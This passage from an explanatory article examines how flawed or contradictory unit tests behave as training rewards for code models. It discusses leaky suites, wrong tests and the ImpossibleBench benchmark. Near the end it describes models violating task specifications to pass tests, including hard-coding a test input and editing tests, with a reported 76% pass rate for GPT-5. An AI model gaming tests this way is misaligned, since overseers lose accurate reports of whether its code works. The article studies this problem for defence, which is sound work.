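| 5 of 5 | 33% | 0.3% | 2% |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | 3% | 15% |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 18% | 45% |

If programs can fail one test and still earn the reward, the share of correct programs rewarded more than doubles, and few wrong ones get through. Allowing two failures widens the gap between the shares of correct and wrong programs rewarded from 70 points to 77 if errors are independent, but narrows it from 58 to 49 if the tests and programs share mistakes. The number of failures that is safe to allow therefore depends on whether the same model wrote both.

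Tolerating failed tests is also riskier when a bug is subtle, because the calculation assumes that a wrong program fails most correct tests. If only one test in a suite of five catches the bug, the buggy program passes the other four, and a rule that allows one failure gives it full reward. A graded score has the same weakness to a lesser degree, since the program still gets 0.8.

### Missing tests and wrong tests

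Zhang's experiment of July 2026, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, examines false passes during training. It was preregistered, meaning its plan was fixed before it ran. The false passes came from missing tests, not wrong expected outputs, so the experiment is relevant to suites that are too loose, such as one with only neutral `median` tests.

A suite that only lacks tests still passes every correct program, so *J* can't fall below zero. A misguided test also rejects correct programs, which can make *J* negative, and training then favours the bug. Results from a leaky suite therefore probably understate the effect of the same number of false passes caused by wrong expected outputs.

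### When only a wrong program can pass

In the extreme case, a test contradicts the specification, so every correct program fails it. The hard LiveCodeBench problems in Chen and colleagues' study came close to this. The study's percentages fit 116 problems, which would mean 464 first programs from the four models. About 30 were correct, and none of those passed its model's own tests. About seven programs passed, and all were wrong. A reward for passing every test would have gone only to wrong programs. Seven programs are too few to estimate a rate, and some may have passed because the tests were too easy rather than because they contained the same mistake as the tests.

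A model rewarded for passing a wrong test can learn the bug only if it sometimes writes a program that passes. If the only test is `median([1,2,3,4]) == 3`, a model that always averages the two middle values learns nothing, while one that sometimes returns the upper middle value learns the bug. Wrong tests that come from a natural misreading of the task are therefore more dangerous than those that come from random slips, because the model is more likely to write a program that passes them.

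This reasoning assumes that the model can't see the tests. If it can, it could also pass by returning 3 for that one list and the correct median for all others. It would then learn to follow the test when it conflicts with the specification, a habit that could carry over to other tasks.

ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, measures how often models violate a task's written description to pass its tests. They changed the tests in tasks from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench to conflict with the description, for instance by slightly altering an expected value. They told models to follow the description if the two disagreed, so any program that passed had to violate it. On the SWE-bench tasks with a slightly altered value, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time.

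The benchmark evaluates finished models that can read the tests and, in some set-ups, edit them. It shows that a capable model often finds a way to pass, but it can't show what a model would learn from training on contradictory tests, because it does no such training. If a developer used tests like these as a reward and let the model see them, many groups of programs would contain at least one that passed, and training would reinforce it. If the tests were hidden, the model would have to arrive at the wrong value by itself, and the 76% figure is little evidence of how often that would happen.
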